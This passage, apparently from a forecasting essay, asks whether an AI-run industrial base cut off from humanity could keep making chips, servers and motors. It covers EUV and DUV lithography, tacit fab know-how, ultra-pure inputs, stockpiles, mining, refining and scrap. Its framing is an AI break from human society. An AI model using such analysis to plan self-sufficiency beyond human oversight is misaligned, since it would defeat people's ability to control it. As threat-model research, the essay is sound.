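China is making a much larger attempt, also under export controls. Its leading chipmaker, SMIC, makes 5 to 7 nm chips with ASML's DUV scanners. That takes many more steps than using EUV and costs several times as much, according to an unnamed industry expert in The Insider's *Китай впервые начал серийное производство отечественных DUV-литографов, поставку которых запрещают США*. SMIC made the Kirin 9030 Pro, China's most advanced chip when it launched in late 2025. Kwang and Lee, in *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?*, report that SemiAnalysis judged it to perform like a flagship Android phone chip from three years earlier. Because SMIC used ASML's scanners, these chips are evidence only of what a fab can do without EUV.

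China has been slow to replace ASML's DUV machines. The expert in The Insider says that the Shanghai toolmaker SMEE had been promising a 28 nm scanner for about ten years but had put nothing better than a 90 nm one into production. In July 2026 The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* reported that a state-owned company, Aishengna, had absorbed SMEE's team and others and begun producing immersion scanners. It planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, but the machines still needed testing. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, compares the five with ASML's 130 a year and finds Chinese toolmakers much stronger in etching and deposition.

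A month earlier, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had predicted that China would make immersion scanners on a commercial scale in the mid-2030s. *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) presents the July news as an embarrassment for that forecast. Five untested machines are not yet commercial scale, so the forecast may still be right, though five machines might be plenty for the example base.

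China also has an EUV prototype. TrendForce (2025), summarising a Reuters investigation, reports that it was complete by early 2025 and produces EUV light, but had made no working chips as of December that year. The government's target for working chips was 2028, though Reuters's sources thought 2030 more realistic. Asia Times reports that the prototype nearly fills a factory floor and that the wider effort involves thousands of engineers. The team salvaged parts from older ASML machines and bought others through middlemen, so the prototype contains many of what closure accounting calls vitamins, parts that a system can't make for itself. TechRepublic describes the mirrors as one of the biggest remaining hurdles.

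In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed an EUV light source that it says has 90 per cent Chinese components and will be ready for sale in three to five years. Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, reports that experts doubt China can build a viable EUV scanner within a decade. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, suggested that China might be publicising prototypes to persuade the United States and its allies to lift export controls. A Huawei executive confirmed that China is developing an EUV scanner but gave no date, according to *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026). Huawei is meanwhile rearranging circuits to shorten signal paths.

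The doubts concern commercial use, which demands more than a small base would. According to *Китай впервые показал прототип собственного источника EUV-излучения для передовой литографии* (2026), Langdao reports over 15 watts of EUV light and more than 100 hours of continuous running. Commercial scanners need hundreds of watts. ASML got 125 wafers an hour from 250 watts. If speed is proportional to power, 15 watts would give 7.5 an hour, and the example base's 26,600 passes would take about 148 days. A source too weak for commercial use could therefore be strong enough for the base, if the full 15 watts reach the scanner's optics and the beam stays steady. The base would still need the mirrors, stages and masks.

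### Knowledge that isn't in the textbooks

Even a base with every machine might lack the knowledge to run them. In his debate with Cotra, Lee asked what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained. He thought it quite possible that the rest of humanity would need decades to restart the fabs. Thousands of people in Taiwan know things such as which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular fault, and much of this knowledge is tacit, meaning nobody has written it down. Lee sees similar gaps in written knowledge throughout the economy.

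Cotra gave two replies. One is that AI systems would already have learned the work, because companies can profit from training them to do what Taiwanese technicians do. The other is that AI systems may become good enough at learning to recover any missing knowledge by reading textbooks, doing the job badly at first and experimenting.

Lee questioned whether fabs have much profit motive to replace their remaining workers. He suspected that fabs have already automated most routine tasks and keep people mainly to fix machines, so replacing them would save wages without making the fab much faster. Cotra answered that the pressure to automate comes from the need for more fabs, since AI companies want more chips than TSMC can make. Lee agreed that building more fabs would be profitable, but wondered whether the main obstacle to building them in America was the difficulty of moving Taiwanese expertise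 there. He said he didn't know the industry well enough to hold a strong view.

Chipmakers' yields offer some support for Lee. The blogger dnhkng claims in *The Silicon Leash* that TSMC gets over 90 per cent working chips at 3 nm while Samsung gets about 50 per cent with the same ASML equipment, and attributes the gap to unwritten experience. These yields are unofficial, and Samsung's 3 nm process uses a different transistor design, which may explain part of the gap. The gap would also matter much less to a base than to a company. Raising the yield from 50 to 90 per cent would save the example base at most 600 wafers a year. The base could do without most of TSMC's advantage over Samsung, but it would still need the knowledge to make any working chips at all.

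China's EUV prototype is a closer test, because its builders could copy scanner parts and read the published science. A source told Reuters that the work would have been impossible without the knowledge of former ASML engineers, according to heise online's *China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography system*. That supports Lee's view that machines and documents aren't enough, at least for human engineers working to a deadline. It also suggests that a small number of people can have much of the missing knowledge, which would make that knowledge easier for an AI system to acquire before any break with humanity.

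Some of that transfer has begun. ASML uses AI to predict failures and diagnose faults, is building AI agents to trace their causes, and is adopting models that the French company Mistral has trained on ASML's source code and documents. ASML says that EUV systems still rely heavily on human expertise and that engineers check the AI's conclusions. Companies are therefore trying to do what Cotra's first reply describes, but the most difficult machines are the furthest from automation.

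The slowness of the process is a problem for her second reply. If a full trial takes three to six months, ten trials in a row take two and a half to five years, however quickly the AI interprets the results. Engineers shorten trials by testing a few steps at a time, and an almost empty fab could move wafers faster because much of the usual delay comes from wafers waiting in queues. A small fab also has fewer wafers to learn from. Dnhkng describes TSMC's settings as the product of millions of wafers, and at 1,330 a year the example base would take about 750 years to process its first million. An AI system would have to learn far more from each wafer than the industry has, or practise in larger fabs while people are still running them.

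## Ultra-pure and single-source inputs to chips

A fab with every machine and all the know-how would still stop without wafers, gases, acids and resists. Many of these have to be purer than any other industry needs, and several come mostly from one or two firms or a single country. Losing the supply of some could stop the example base within a year, while enough of others to last for decades would fit in a shipping container.

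### What purity means

Chipmakers describe the purity of silicon by counting nines. "Eleven nines" means 99.999999999 per cent pure, or one foreign atom in every 100 billion. A cubic centimetre of silicon holds 5 × 10<sup>22</sup> atoms, so even at this purity it contains about 500 billion foreign atoms.

Chip inputs must be ultra-pure because fabs control how silicon conducts by adding tiny amounts of other elements. A lightly doped region may have one boron atom for every 50 million silicon atoms, or 20 parts per billion. Stray phosphorus at the same concentration would cancel the boron's effect. Iron and copper create paths for current to leak, and sodium drifts through a transistor's insulating layer and changes the voltage at which it switches.

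How much of an impurity a chip can tolerate depends on the element. Finished silicon crystals usually contain 10 parts per million or more of oxygen, which is mostly harmless, so the eleven-nines purity figure excludes it. Purity limits also apply to everything that touches the wafer. In early 2019, one faulty batch of photoresist, the light-sensitive coating, spoiled so many wafers that TSMC lost about $550 million in revenue.

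### Refining silicon and growing crystals

The crude silicon that comes out of a furnace is about 99 per cent pure. It is hard to purify as a solid, so the Siemens process turns it into a liquid, distils the liquid and turns it back:

1. Ground silicon reacts with hydrogen chloride at about 300 °C to form trichlorosilane, which boils at 32 °C.
2. Tall columns distil the trichlorosilane repeatedly to separate it from compounds of boron, phosphorus and metals.
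3. A reactor passes the vapour, mixed with hydrogen, over thin silicon rods that an electric current heats to about 1,100 °C. Pure silicon settles on the rods, which thicken over several days.
4. The plant collects the leftover gases and uses them again.

Next, a crystal grower melts the silicon in a quartz crucible, touches the surface with a seed crystal and slowly pulls the seed upwards while turning it. The melt freezes onto the seed as a single crystal. This step removes most metals, because they tend to stay in the liquid. The concentration of iron in the crystal is only about a hundred-thousandth of that in the melt. Boron's is about 80 per cent of that in the melt, so the distillation has to remove it first.

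Molten silicon slowly dissolves the crucible wall, releasing any impurities in the quartz into the melt. The crucible softens in the heat and cracks when it cools, so a chip-grade crucible rarely lasts more than one run.

### Inputs that depend on geology

The best natural quartz for crucibles comes from Spruce Pine, a town of about 2,000 people in North Carolina. According to Medina's *Spruce Pine*, molten rock cooled there deep underground and away from water, which left the minerals almost free of impurities. Two firms, Sibelco and The Quartz Corp, mine it. Semiconductor Digest puts their share of ultra-pure quartz at about 95 per cent. ABC News' *North Carolina maker of high-purity quartz back operating post-Helene* includes an estimate that 70 to 90 per cent of the crucibles for chip silicon use Spruce Pine quartz.

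China is trying to replace quartz from Spruce Pine. The US Geological Survey summary *Quartz (High-Purity and Industrial Cultured Crystal)* (Goodin, 2026) reports that quartz from new Chinese deposits reached 99.995 to 99.998 per cent purity in early tests, which leaves 20 to 50 parts per million of impurities, compared with fewer than 10 at Spruce Pine. A solar analyst says in Yicai Global's *China Adds High-Purity Quartz to Nation's List of Mineral Species, Boosting Self-Sufficiency* that crucibles made from Chinese sand have lasted as long as expected in trials. Chips are more demanding. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese quartz approved for semiconductor equipment and DRAM manufacturing* reports that a Chinese memory maker has accepted local quartz for furnace parts, but the supplier still can't make crucibles good enough for chip wafers.

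Factories can also grow quartz. Goodin puts cultured quartz at about $200 a kilogram, at least 16 times the price of the best mined quartz, so crucible makers seldom use it. The price would matter little to a base that needed only a few tons. Some crucible makers already line their products with synthetic silica, which chemical plants can make from silicon tetrachloride, a by-product of the Siemens process.

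Both firms stopped work on 26 September 2024 because of Hurricane Helene, and Sibelco resumed production and shipments on 10 October, according to Project Blue's *Sibelco rushes to re-establish HPQ production*. Sibelco's finished stock was unharmed, and TechInsights' *Chip Wars* judged the effect on chip markets "virtually non-existent". But two weeks is a short test, because buyers can hold stocks that last much longer. Chinese solar firms alone held about four months' supply of imported sand in June 2025, according to SMM's *Normal production and delivery of imported high-purity quartz sand for PV crucibles* (2025). If the mines closed for good, Ethan Mollick of the Wharton business school expects a few years of severe disruption while other methods scaled up, according to Morphy's *Two mines in North Carolina are key suppliers*.

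Helium supply also depends on geology, because helium collects in certain natural gas fields. *Helium and Rare Gases* (Goodin, 2026) puts world output in 2025 at about 190 million cubic metres, including 81 million from the United States and 63 million from Qatar. Fabs use helium to cool wafers, find leaks in vacuum chambers and carry reactive gases. *The global helium shortage is a direct threat* (Tom's Hardware) calls it irreplaceable in all these uses, but Goodin notes that argon and other rare gases can replace helium where a process only needs an inert atmosphere.

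The 2026 helium shortage has lasted far longer than Helene's interruption. Iranian strikes hit Qatar's main plant on 28 February, and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz blocked shipments. Taiwan had bought nearly 88 per cent of its imported helium from Qatar in 2025 (Hsiao, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*, 2026). By late March the shortage was affecting production at some equipment suppliers (Reuters, *Helium Shortage Has Started Impacting Tech Supply Chains, Execs Say*, 2026). China later imposed a temporary export ban.

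In November, about 30 per cent of the world's helium supply was still missing, but a chemist interviewed for Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) had not heard of any plants closing. Asian buyers had turned to American helium, and chipmakers can outbid most other users because helium is a small part of their costs. The shortage therefore shows how fabs cope with a partial loss when they can buy helium that would otherwise go to uses such as party balloons and welding, but not how they would cope with no helium at all.

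### Inputs that depend on know-how

Japanese firms make about 90 per cent of photoresist, although its raw materials are ordinary. A modern resist contains a polymer and a compound that releases acid when light hits it. The acid makes the exposed polymer soluble (or insoluble, in some resists), so a developer solution can wash part of the film away. Suppliers keep their recipes secret and adjust them to each fab's process, and a fab may spend a year or more testing a replacement.

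Hydrofluoric acid strips silicon oxide from wafers. Chemical plants make hydrogen fluoride from the mineral fluorspar and sulphuric acid, then distil it and dissolve it in pure water. Arsenic is among the hardest impurities to remove, and it matters because it is a dopant, which changes how silicon conducts electricity. Japanese firms had perhaps 70 per cent of the market for the purest grades in 2019.

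That July, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan began to require a licence for each export of certain resists and hydrogen fluoride to South Korea. Korean chipmakers kept producing. Korean chemical firms were supplying replacement hydrofluoric acid within months, and the value of hydrogen fluoride imports from Japan fell by more than four-fifths between 2018 and 2020. EUV resist took much longer to replace. Samsung bought some from a Belgian plant part-owned by a Japanese firm, and did not begin using a Korean EUV resist in production until about 2022. A base could likewise expect to take much longer to replace a complicated mixture with a secret recipe than a simple chemical that needs extreme purification.

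Production of the insulating film in chip packages is even more concentrated. The film, an epoxy resin filled with fine silica, separates the layers of copper wiring in the substrate, the small board under a processor. The Japanese company Ajinomoto makes over 95 per cent of it, though another Japanese company, Sekisui, sells a rival product. The effect of a long stoppage at Ajinomoto is untested. Substrates ran short from about 2020 to 2022, but mainly because there were too few substrate factories.

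### By-products with small markets

Neon makes up over 95 per cent of the gas in the lasers of deep-ultraviolet scanners. Air contains 18 parts per million of neon, so supply doesn't depend on mineral deposits, but collecting it is profitable only as a sideline at very large air separation plants, such as those that supply steelworks with oxygen. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, two Ukrainian firms purified about half of the world's chip-grade neon. Both stopped, and prices rose several-fold. Chipmakers used up stocks, recycled gas and found other suppliers. Goodin reports that American neon imports doubled between 2021 and 2025, although Russian and Ukrainian supply was still limited, and that most of the new rare-gas plants are in Asia.

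Gallium is a by-product of refining bauxite into alumina, the raw material for aluminium. Its compounds are used in some power converters and in lasers for optical links. China accounts for 99 per cent of primary production, about 900 tons a year, according to *Gallium* (Schnebele, 2026). At the average American import price of $580 a kilogram, that output would be worth only about $520 million. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped production between 2013 and 2016, and plants there and elsewhere still have an estimated 100 tons of idle capacity. China banned exports to the United States in December 2024 and suspended the ban for a year in November 2025. American imports of gallium metal still more than doubled in 2025.

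The same ban had more effect on germanium, a by-product of zinc ores and coal used in optical fibre and some transistors. Tolcin (2026), in *Germanium*, reports that the price rose from $3,150 to $5,380 a kilogram between January and October 2025, while American imports fell by two-thirds over the year. *Warfighter Advantage* (2025), a student report from the Eisenhower School, an American military college, puts China's share of production at 93 per cent, but Tolcin warns that the available production estimates are hard to verify.

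### Four questions for each input

For each input, an assessor can check whether the base could make it another way, recycle it, do without it, or store enough for the period required. One of these options is enough if it would clearly work and doesn't depend on another missing input.

| Input | Another way to make it | Recycling | Doing without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crucible quartz | Synthetic silica or cultured quartz | Little | Crucible-free growth, for wafers up to 200 mm |
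| Helium | Extract it from air | Yes, with recovery equipment | In some purging, using argon or nitrogen |
| Neon | Any large air separation plant | Yes | Only with other lithography |
| Photoresist | Simpler polymers | No | No |
| Hydrofluoric acid | Fluorspar and sulphuric acid | Partly | In some steps |
| Packaging film | Other epoxy films | No | Ceramic packages, with coarser wiring |
| Gallium | Bauxite or zinc residues | From factory scrap | Mostly, using silicon and copper cables |
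| Germanium | Zinc ores or coal ash | From factory scrap | Mostly, with slower transistors |

These alternatives often reduce speed or quality. In crucible-free growth, a coil melts a narrow band of a hanging silicon rod, so the melt touches no container. The crystals are very pure but too narrow for the 300 mm wafers that the most advanced fabs use. Acrylic is an easy polymer to make and works as an electron-beam resist, but it needs roughly ten times the charge of a modern resist. The example base would therefore need about 90 electron-beam machines to draw its fine layers, instead of nine. Acrylic also stands up poorly to etching.

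### A stockpile for the example base

The stock that a base needs is:

stock = yearly use × (1 − fraction recycled) × years

This works only if the material keeps for that long. Suppose the example base processes 10,000 wafers a year, near the top of the range it might need, and recycles nothing. The quantities per wafer below are rough assumptions.

| Input | Assumed use | Tons a year | Tons for 20 years | Storage life |
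|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrofluoric acid | 1 kg per wafer | 10 | 200 | 1–2 years before it needs purifying again |
| Photoresist | 80 coats of 2 ml per wafer | 1.6 | Would spoil | 6–12 months, refrigerated |
| Crucible quartz | Ten 60 kg crucibles, plus sand lost in making them | 1 | 20 | No limit |
| Helium | 240 litres of gas per wafer | 0.4 | 8 | Decades in sealed cylinders |
| Packaging film | 20 layers per accelerator, half wasted | 0.26 | Would spoil | Months, refrigerated |
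| Neon | 10 litres per wafer | 0.09 | 1.8 | Decades in sealed cylinders |
| Germanium | 5 g per wafer | 0.05 | 1 | No limit |
| Gallium | 10 kg in total | 0.01 | 0.2 | No limit |

The quartz figure comes from the weight of silicon. A 300 mm wafer weighs about 130 grams, and sawing and trimming waste more than another 130 grams, so 10,000 wafers a year take about 3 tons of silicon. At 300 kg of silicon per crucible, that takes ten crucibles a year. Twenty years' supply of quartz sand would fit in one shipping container. The solar panels that power the base would also need quartz, at 25 to 30 tons per gigawatt of wafers according to pv magazine.

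The helium figure is less certain. *China's helium export ban rattles semiconductor supply chain*, in Business Today, quotes an industry consultant who gives 240 litres of liquid helium for each 2 nm wafer. That can't be right, because a million such wafers would take nearly all the world's yearly output, but 240 litres of gas is plausible. A small fab would waste more per wafer, since leaks and purges continue while machines sit idle. Even at ten times that gas figure, the base would use only 4 tons a year. Recycling 80 per cent of the helium would cut the stock needed for 20 years to a fifth.

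Helium could also come from the air, which contains 5 parts per million. To collect 0.4 tons a year, a plant that lost no helium would have to process about 53,000 cubic metres of air an hour, which is within the range of ordinary industrial air separation. The same air would contain over 80 times as much neon as the base needs. Existing stocks of gallium would be enough. Schnebele puts American consumers' stocks at 3.4 tons at the end of 2025, which would supply the base for 340 years.

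Photoresist is the problem, because nearly all of any initial stock would be useless after about a year. The fab would stop unless the base could make more by then. Storing the dry ingredients separately would probably help. The base could also use the resist before it spoiled and stockpile the chips, which should keep much longer. A fab that can process 20,000 wafers a month could make 24 years' worth of chips in one year, using about 38 tons of resist, if the other materials were available.

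### One replacement or hundreds

Past supply shocks support the optimistic view that monopolies exist for economic reasons and that other producers can replace them. Chipmakers got through the loss of Ukraine's neon and Japan's tighter export controls without long stoppages. A second gallium plant makes little sense when the first can supply everyone more cheaply, but several plants that have since closed did produce gallium.

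On a pessimistic reading, a base may have to replace hundreds of inputs at once. BRG's *When the Chips Are Down* describes chip supply as a stack of chokepoints, from minerals and gases to design software. Globaia's *Machine Intelligence Infrastructure*, a map of AI's supply chain, marks 32 of its 109 stages as chokepoints, and each stage covers many products. Pirrone and colleagues model the AI industry with O-ring theory, in which inputs multiply instead of adding up, so if one falls to zero, output does too. If a base had an independent 90 per cent chance of replacing each of 32 inputs before stocks of it ran out, it would have about a 3 per cent chance of replacing them all. At 99 per cent each, the chance would be about 72 per cent.

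The calculation is too pessimistic in one way, because an AI system that could solve one of these chemical problems could probably solve many others, and could try again after a failure. But the past shocks are also weaker evidence than they seem, because each removed only one or a few inputs while the rest of world industry carried on. When Korean firms replaced Japanese acid, they could still buy fluorspar products from China, plastic-lined tanks and instruments to measure impurities. A base that lost all these suppliers at once would have to rebuild them in the right order, and the purity of each chemical would depend on the pipes, filters and instruments that handled it.

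An industrial base that inherited the world's industry would start with the monopolies' plants intact. Having so few sites might then help, since two quartz mines are easier to automate than 50. The base would still have to run the Spruce Pine mines, Ajinomoto's factories and Japan's photoresist plants, ship their products across oceans, and stock enough to keep going if a hurricane stopped production.

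## Mining and refining

The example base's chips use only tens of tons of material a year, most of it extremely pure. Its servers, cables, robots and machine tools need much larger amounts of ordinary metal, along with acids, oils and plastics that lists of critical minerals usually leave out. A designer has to work out how many different materials the base needs and how small the plants making them can be.

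### How many elements a base needs

Published figures for the number of elements in chips vary widely, mainly because sources count different things. Applied Materials' *Products & Technologies* gives more than 25 for the most advanced chips and about eight for early ones. USGS's *Computer Chip Comparison* gives 12 for the 1980s, 16 for the 1990s and more than 60 by the 2000s. *Purer than pure* (Roussilhe, Pirson and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the industry needs over 85 per cent of all non-radioactive elements, or about 70. That figure includes elements that fabs use in processing but that don't end up in chips. An industrial base has to supply those too, so the higher counts are the safer guide, though some of the elements may serve only one company's process.

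Most of these elements add almost nothing to the weight of a machine:

| Product | Needed in bulk | Needed in small amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and circuit boards | Silicon, copper, tin, glass fibre, epoxy | Boron, phosphorus, arsenic, germanium, titanium, cobalt, tungsten, tantalum, hafnium, nickel, palladium, silver, gold |
| Motors | Iron, silicon, copper, aluminium | Neodymium, praseodymium, dysprosium, boron, manganese |
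| Cables | Copper, aluminium, polyethylene, glass | Germanium, in optical fibre |
| Solar panels | Glass, aluminium, silicon, plastic film | Silver, tin, phosphorus, boron or gallium |

*From FLOPs to Footprints* (2025) reports a chemical analysis of an Nvidia A100 that found 32 elements. Copper, iron, tin, silicon and nickel make up most of the mass, and precious metals are present only in traces. Copper far outweighs the others, and most of it is in the heat sink. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) uses the same analysis to calculate that training a set of Portuguese language models used up hardware containing 307 grams of copper, 10 grams of iron and less than 5 grams each of tin, silicon and nickel.

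The example base replaces 2,500 servers a year. Suppose each weighs 130 kg, including 24 kg of accelerators that are mostly copper, and the rest has the same composition as an ordinary server. *Expert Assessment* (2025) puts an ordinary server at 15.8 kg, with 12.3 kg of iron and its alloys and 1 kg of copper. The base would then need about 200 tons of iron and steel, 70 tons of copper and 30 tons of aluminium and other metals a year. If the data centre's cables and transformers contain 4,000 tons of copper and last 30 years, replacing them raises the copper needed to about 200 tons a year.

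Small plants can handle these amounts. A furnace that melts a ton of steel at a time would need about 200 batches, and a single modern aluminium cell, which makes about 2 tons a day, would make enough in a few weeks. Modern blast furnaces typically make over a million tons of iron a year, which is their minimum efficient scale, but much smaller furnaces also work. Those of the eighteenth century made less than 2,000 tons a year.

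### Copper from ore to wire

A typical copper mine digs ore containing about 0.5 per cent copper, mostly in compounds with iron and sulphur. Turning it into wire takes six stages:

1. The mine breaks the rock with explosives, usually ammonium nitrate and fuel oil, and trucks carry it to a crusher.
2. Mills full of steel balls grind it to powder. The balls wear away at roughly half a kilogram per ton of ore.
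3. In flotation tanks, a chemical called a xanthate coats the copper minerals so that they stick to air bubbles and rise as froth. This gives a concentrate of 25 to 30 per cent copper. The other 98 per cent of the ore goes to a waste pond.
4. A furnace at about 1,250 °C burns off much of the sulphur, and sand added to the melt carries away iron as slag. A second furnace leaves metal that is about 99 per cent copper.
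5. An electrolysis plant hangs slabs of this metal in a bath of sulphuric acid and copper sulphate. Over a week or two, a current moves the copper onto plates at 99.99 per cent purity. Gold, silver, selenium and tellurium collect in the sludge.
6. A mill casts the copper into rod and pulls it through a series of dies with an oily lubricant. Another machine adds varnish or plastic insulation.

If the mine recovers 90 per cent of the copper, each ton of copper takes about 220 tons of ore and wears away about 110 kg of steel. The data centre's 200 tons of copper a year would take 44,000 tons of ore, or about 150 loads of a large haul truck. Even for this small amount, the industrial base would need explosives, xanthate, grinding balls, furnace bricks and an acid plant. The furnaces give off sulphur dioxide, which the acid plant would turn into about 3 tons of sulphuric acid per ton of copper.

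### A rare-earth magnet from ore to motor

The strongest permanent magnets are about 30 per cent rare-earth metal, mostly neodymium, and the rest is mainly iron with about 1 per cent boron. As with copper, the mine first grinds the ore and floats off a concentrate. A kiln then bakes the concentrate with sulphuric acid so that the rare earths will dissolve in water. This gives off acidic gases, and many ores leave a residue containing radioactive thorium.

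The hardest step is separating rare earths from one another, because neighbouring elements behave almost identically. The plant stirs the solution with kerosene containing an organic phosphorus compound, which takes up slightly more of one element than the next. It lets the liquids settle, then repeats this in tank after tank. If each stage changes the ratio of two elements by a factor of 1.5, splitting an equal mixture into two products of 99.9 per cent purity takes at least 34 stages (2 × ln 999 ÷ ln 1.5). Neodymium and praseodymium are about that hard to separate, but magnet makers often leave them mixed because the mixture works almost as well. The process uses large amounts of hydrochloric acid and ammonia or caustic soda, and leaves salty waste water.

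Another plant turns the purified rare earths into oxides, then turns the oxides into metal by electrolysis in molten fluoride salts at about 1,050 °C. The magnet factory melts the metal with iron and boron under vacuum, breaks up the alloy with hydrogen and grinds it to grains a few micrometres wide. It presses the powder in a magnetic field so that the grains line up, bakes it solid, grinds it to shape, and coats it with nickel or epoxy against rust. Finally, a strong pulse of current in a coil magnetises the coated piece, which is then ready to glue into a motor.

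Magnets that have to work at high temperatures also need dysprosium, which makes up 2 to 4 per cent of their mass. Binder estimates that a fast-growing economy might have to mine 50 to 100 times as much of the other rare earths to get enough of it. A base could avoid this whole supply chain by accepting heavier motors. In *Are Self-Replicating Machines Feasible?* (2016), the Canadian roboticist Alex Ellery chose a lunar factory motor with wire coils on both the moving and fixed parts and no permanent magnets.

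### Acid, oil and plastic

The world makes over 250 million tons of sulphuric acid a year, mostly for fertiliser, so a base without farms would need much less. Sulphur could still be hard to get. Most of it is a by-product of refining oil and gas, and much of the rest comes from smelters that process sulphide ores. A base that gave up oil and took its copper from scrap would lose both sources. It would have to roast pyrite (iron sulphide) or use up stockpiles of sulphur. Roussilhe and colleagues argue that studies of the chip industry's materials pay too little attention to this kind of dependence on chemical plants.

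Recycling a reagent reduces the need for new supplies but does not eliminate it. A plant that loses 1 per cent of its acid on each pass and makes 50 passes a year has to replace half its stock every year.

Oil refining also supplies petroleum coke, which is usually combined with coal tar to make the carbon electrodes in aluminium smelters. The smelters consume about 400 kg of these electrodes per ton of metal. Gearboxes, pumps and compressors need lubricants, and cables need plastic insulation. Large mining trucks need tyres that contain a lot of natural rubber, which comes from tree plantations. Synthetic rubber, conveyors or steel tracks could remove the need for the plantations.

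Plastics and lubricants can be made without crude oil. Some Chinese plants already make plastics from coal by way of methanol. Ellery describes a similar route for making silicones on the Moon. Methane and steam react over nickel to form carbon monoxide and hydrogen, which are then combined to make methanol. Hydrochloric acid turns the methanol into chloromethane, which reacts with silicon at 370 °C. Adding water then produces silicone oil and regenerates the acid. Other silicones can serve as insulation or rubber. But silicone oil is a poor lubricant for heavily loaded steel gears, and the reaction with silicon needs a catalyst made of copper, which is scarce on the Moon.

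### Mines, common rock and scrap

Inherited mines already have ore, roads and machinery, but they are scattered across the world. A base confined to one site could try digging ordinary rock, which can work for silicon, aluminium and iron because they are abundant in the Earth's crust. Ellery (2025), in *Building Out a Self-Sufficient Industrial Ecology from Aluminium Production on the Moon*, reports a laboratory process that used hydrochloric acid to dissolve the main mineral in imitation lunar soil and produced aluminium wire as feedstock for 3D printers.

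Copper is much harder to get from common rock, which contains perhaps 50 parts per million, so a ton of copper would take at least 20,000 tons of rock. Below about 0.1 per cent, most copper atoms sit inside silicate crystals rather than in separate mineral grains that flotation can collect. A plant has to break down the rock chemically to free them, which takes 100 to 1,000 times as much energy, according to the estimate Binder uses.

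Old cable, by contrast, is mostly copper. Nearly all the copper ever mined, about 800 million tons, is still in use. The table below compares rough amounts of metal in existing products with guesses at what a whole base might need. The guess for copper is 250 times what the data centre itself uses, to cover robots, fabs, power plants and everything else.

| Material | Assumed use (tons a year) | In existing products (tons) | Years of supply | Years if the base can reach only 1% |
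|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iron and steel | 1,000,000 | 30 billion | 30,000 | 300 |
| Aluminium | 100,000 | 1 billion | 10,000 | 100 |
| Copper | 50,000 | 800 million | 16,000 | 160 |
| Rare-earth magnets | 5,000 | 2 million | 400 | 4 |
| Gold | 1 | 200,000 | 200,000 | 2,000 |

These figures assume that the base recovers nothing from its own worn-out equipment. If it recovered 80 per cent, each supply would last five times as long. A base that only maintains itself could therefore go without most metal mines for a very long time, although steel would rust and some copper would be hard to reach. A growing base would use up the scrap much sooner. If its equipment held a million tons of copper at the start, nine doublings would take nearly two-thirds of the world's copper, leaving too little for a tenth.

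Impurities limit what scrap metal can replace. Old copper wire can be made as pure as new copper because it can go through the same electrolysis. Steel scrap picks up copper from motors and wiring. This copper is hard to remove and makes the steel crack during hot rolling, so steelmakers dilute it with iron made from ore. Aluminium scrap retains silicon and other alloying metals. It makes good castings, but the base would need another refining step to turn it into wire.

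Elements used in small quantities are the hardest to recover. HiPEAC, a European computing network, reports that Umicore, one of the most advanced electronics recyclers, extracts 17 of the roughly 60 elements in electronic circuits. Companies have little financial reason to recover the rest, so a base without people might recover more. Recovered silicon, germanium and gallium would still need purifying to chip grade, and it would be easier to make silicon from quartz than from old chips. Cured epoxy and rubber do not melt, so most of the plastic in circuit boards and tyres cannot be remade into the same material. Magnets are easier to recycle because hydrogen crumbles old ones into powder that a factory can press into new ones without separating the elements.

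### Will the ore last?

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that machines making more machines could keep expanding industry until natural resources became scarce. Binder expects that over the first several doublings of the economy, mines for copper, nickel, lead and zinc would come to need two to three times as much capital per ton, and iron mines about 1.5 times as much. This would lower his central estimate of the growth rate, 0.788 a year, by only about 0.02, adding about eight days to the doubling time. The effect is small because mining makes up only about 4 per cent of the supply chain for new capital and most of the metal is iron, which is plentiful.

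Binder treats copper as the tightest constraint among the metals. Average ore grades have fallen from about 2 per cent in 1900 to 0.5 per cent. He assumes that halving the grade doubles the capital needed per ton, so an economy five times as large as today's, mining ore of 0.25 per cent, would need twice as much capital per ton. At ten times the present size, the ore would be close to the grade at which flotation stops working, and Binder thinks the estimate probably no longer holds. Before then, much of the demand could shift to aluminium. An aluminium cable needs 1.6 times the cross-section of a copper one but weighs half as much.

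A commenter on Binder's articles objected that he had left out gold and silver. The commenter roughly calculated that extracting today's output of both from common rock would cost more than the entire economy. The gold figure is plausible. Mines produce about 3,500 tons of gold a year, and common rock contains about 4 parts per billion, so matching that output would take nearly 900 billion tons of rock. Crushing and dissolving it at $100 a ton would cost almost $90 trillion.

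But most gold goes into jewellery and bars, and electronics take less than a tenth. Accelerator circuit boards contain gold, silver, palladium and tantalum, according to *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). If each accelerator and its share of a server needed 1 gram of gold, the example base would use 20 kg a year. Central banks hold about 36,000 tons of gold. Even if the base had to extract its gold from common rock, it would need to mine 5 million tons a year, the output of one medium-sized mine. The objection is therefore stronger against an economy that keeps doubling than against a small base.

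Oil is the exception to Binder's optimism because, unlike metals, most of it is burned, and people have already used about half of what they can recover. He estimates that building a second economy the size of today's would take 700 billion to 1 trillion of the 1.5 trillion barrels remaining. An economy five times today's size would need more oil than can be recovered. Another commenter pointed out that companies already make oil from gas and coal, and Binder replied that his limit applies only to present production methods.

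Limits on oil supply would hardly constrain a base of fixed size that ran its trucks and furnaces on electricity. If it needed 50,000 tons of lubricants and plastics a year, that would be about 370,000 barrels of oil, which the world now pumps in about five minutes.

### Ellery's shorter list

Another response to scarcity is to design machines that use fewer elements. In *Lunar Demandite*, Ellery (2022) starts with the subsystems of a typical robotic spacecraft and looks for lunar materials that could do each job. The structure is iron and aluminium, the wires are aluminium or nickel alloys instead of copper, and the lenses are fused silica. Glass fibre and silicone insulate the wires, and silicone oil lubricates the joints. In a presentation on the same work, Ellery reduces the list to ten basic materials. Salt from Earth supplies sodium and chlorine for reagents that the factory recycles.

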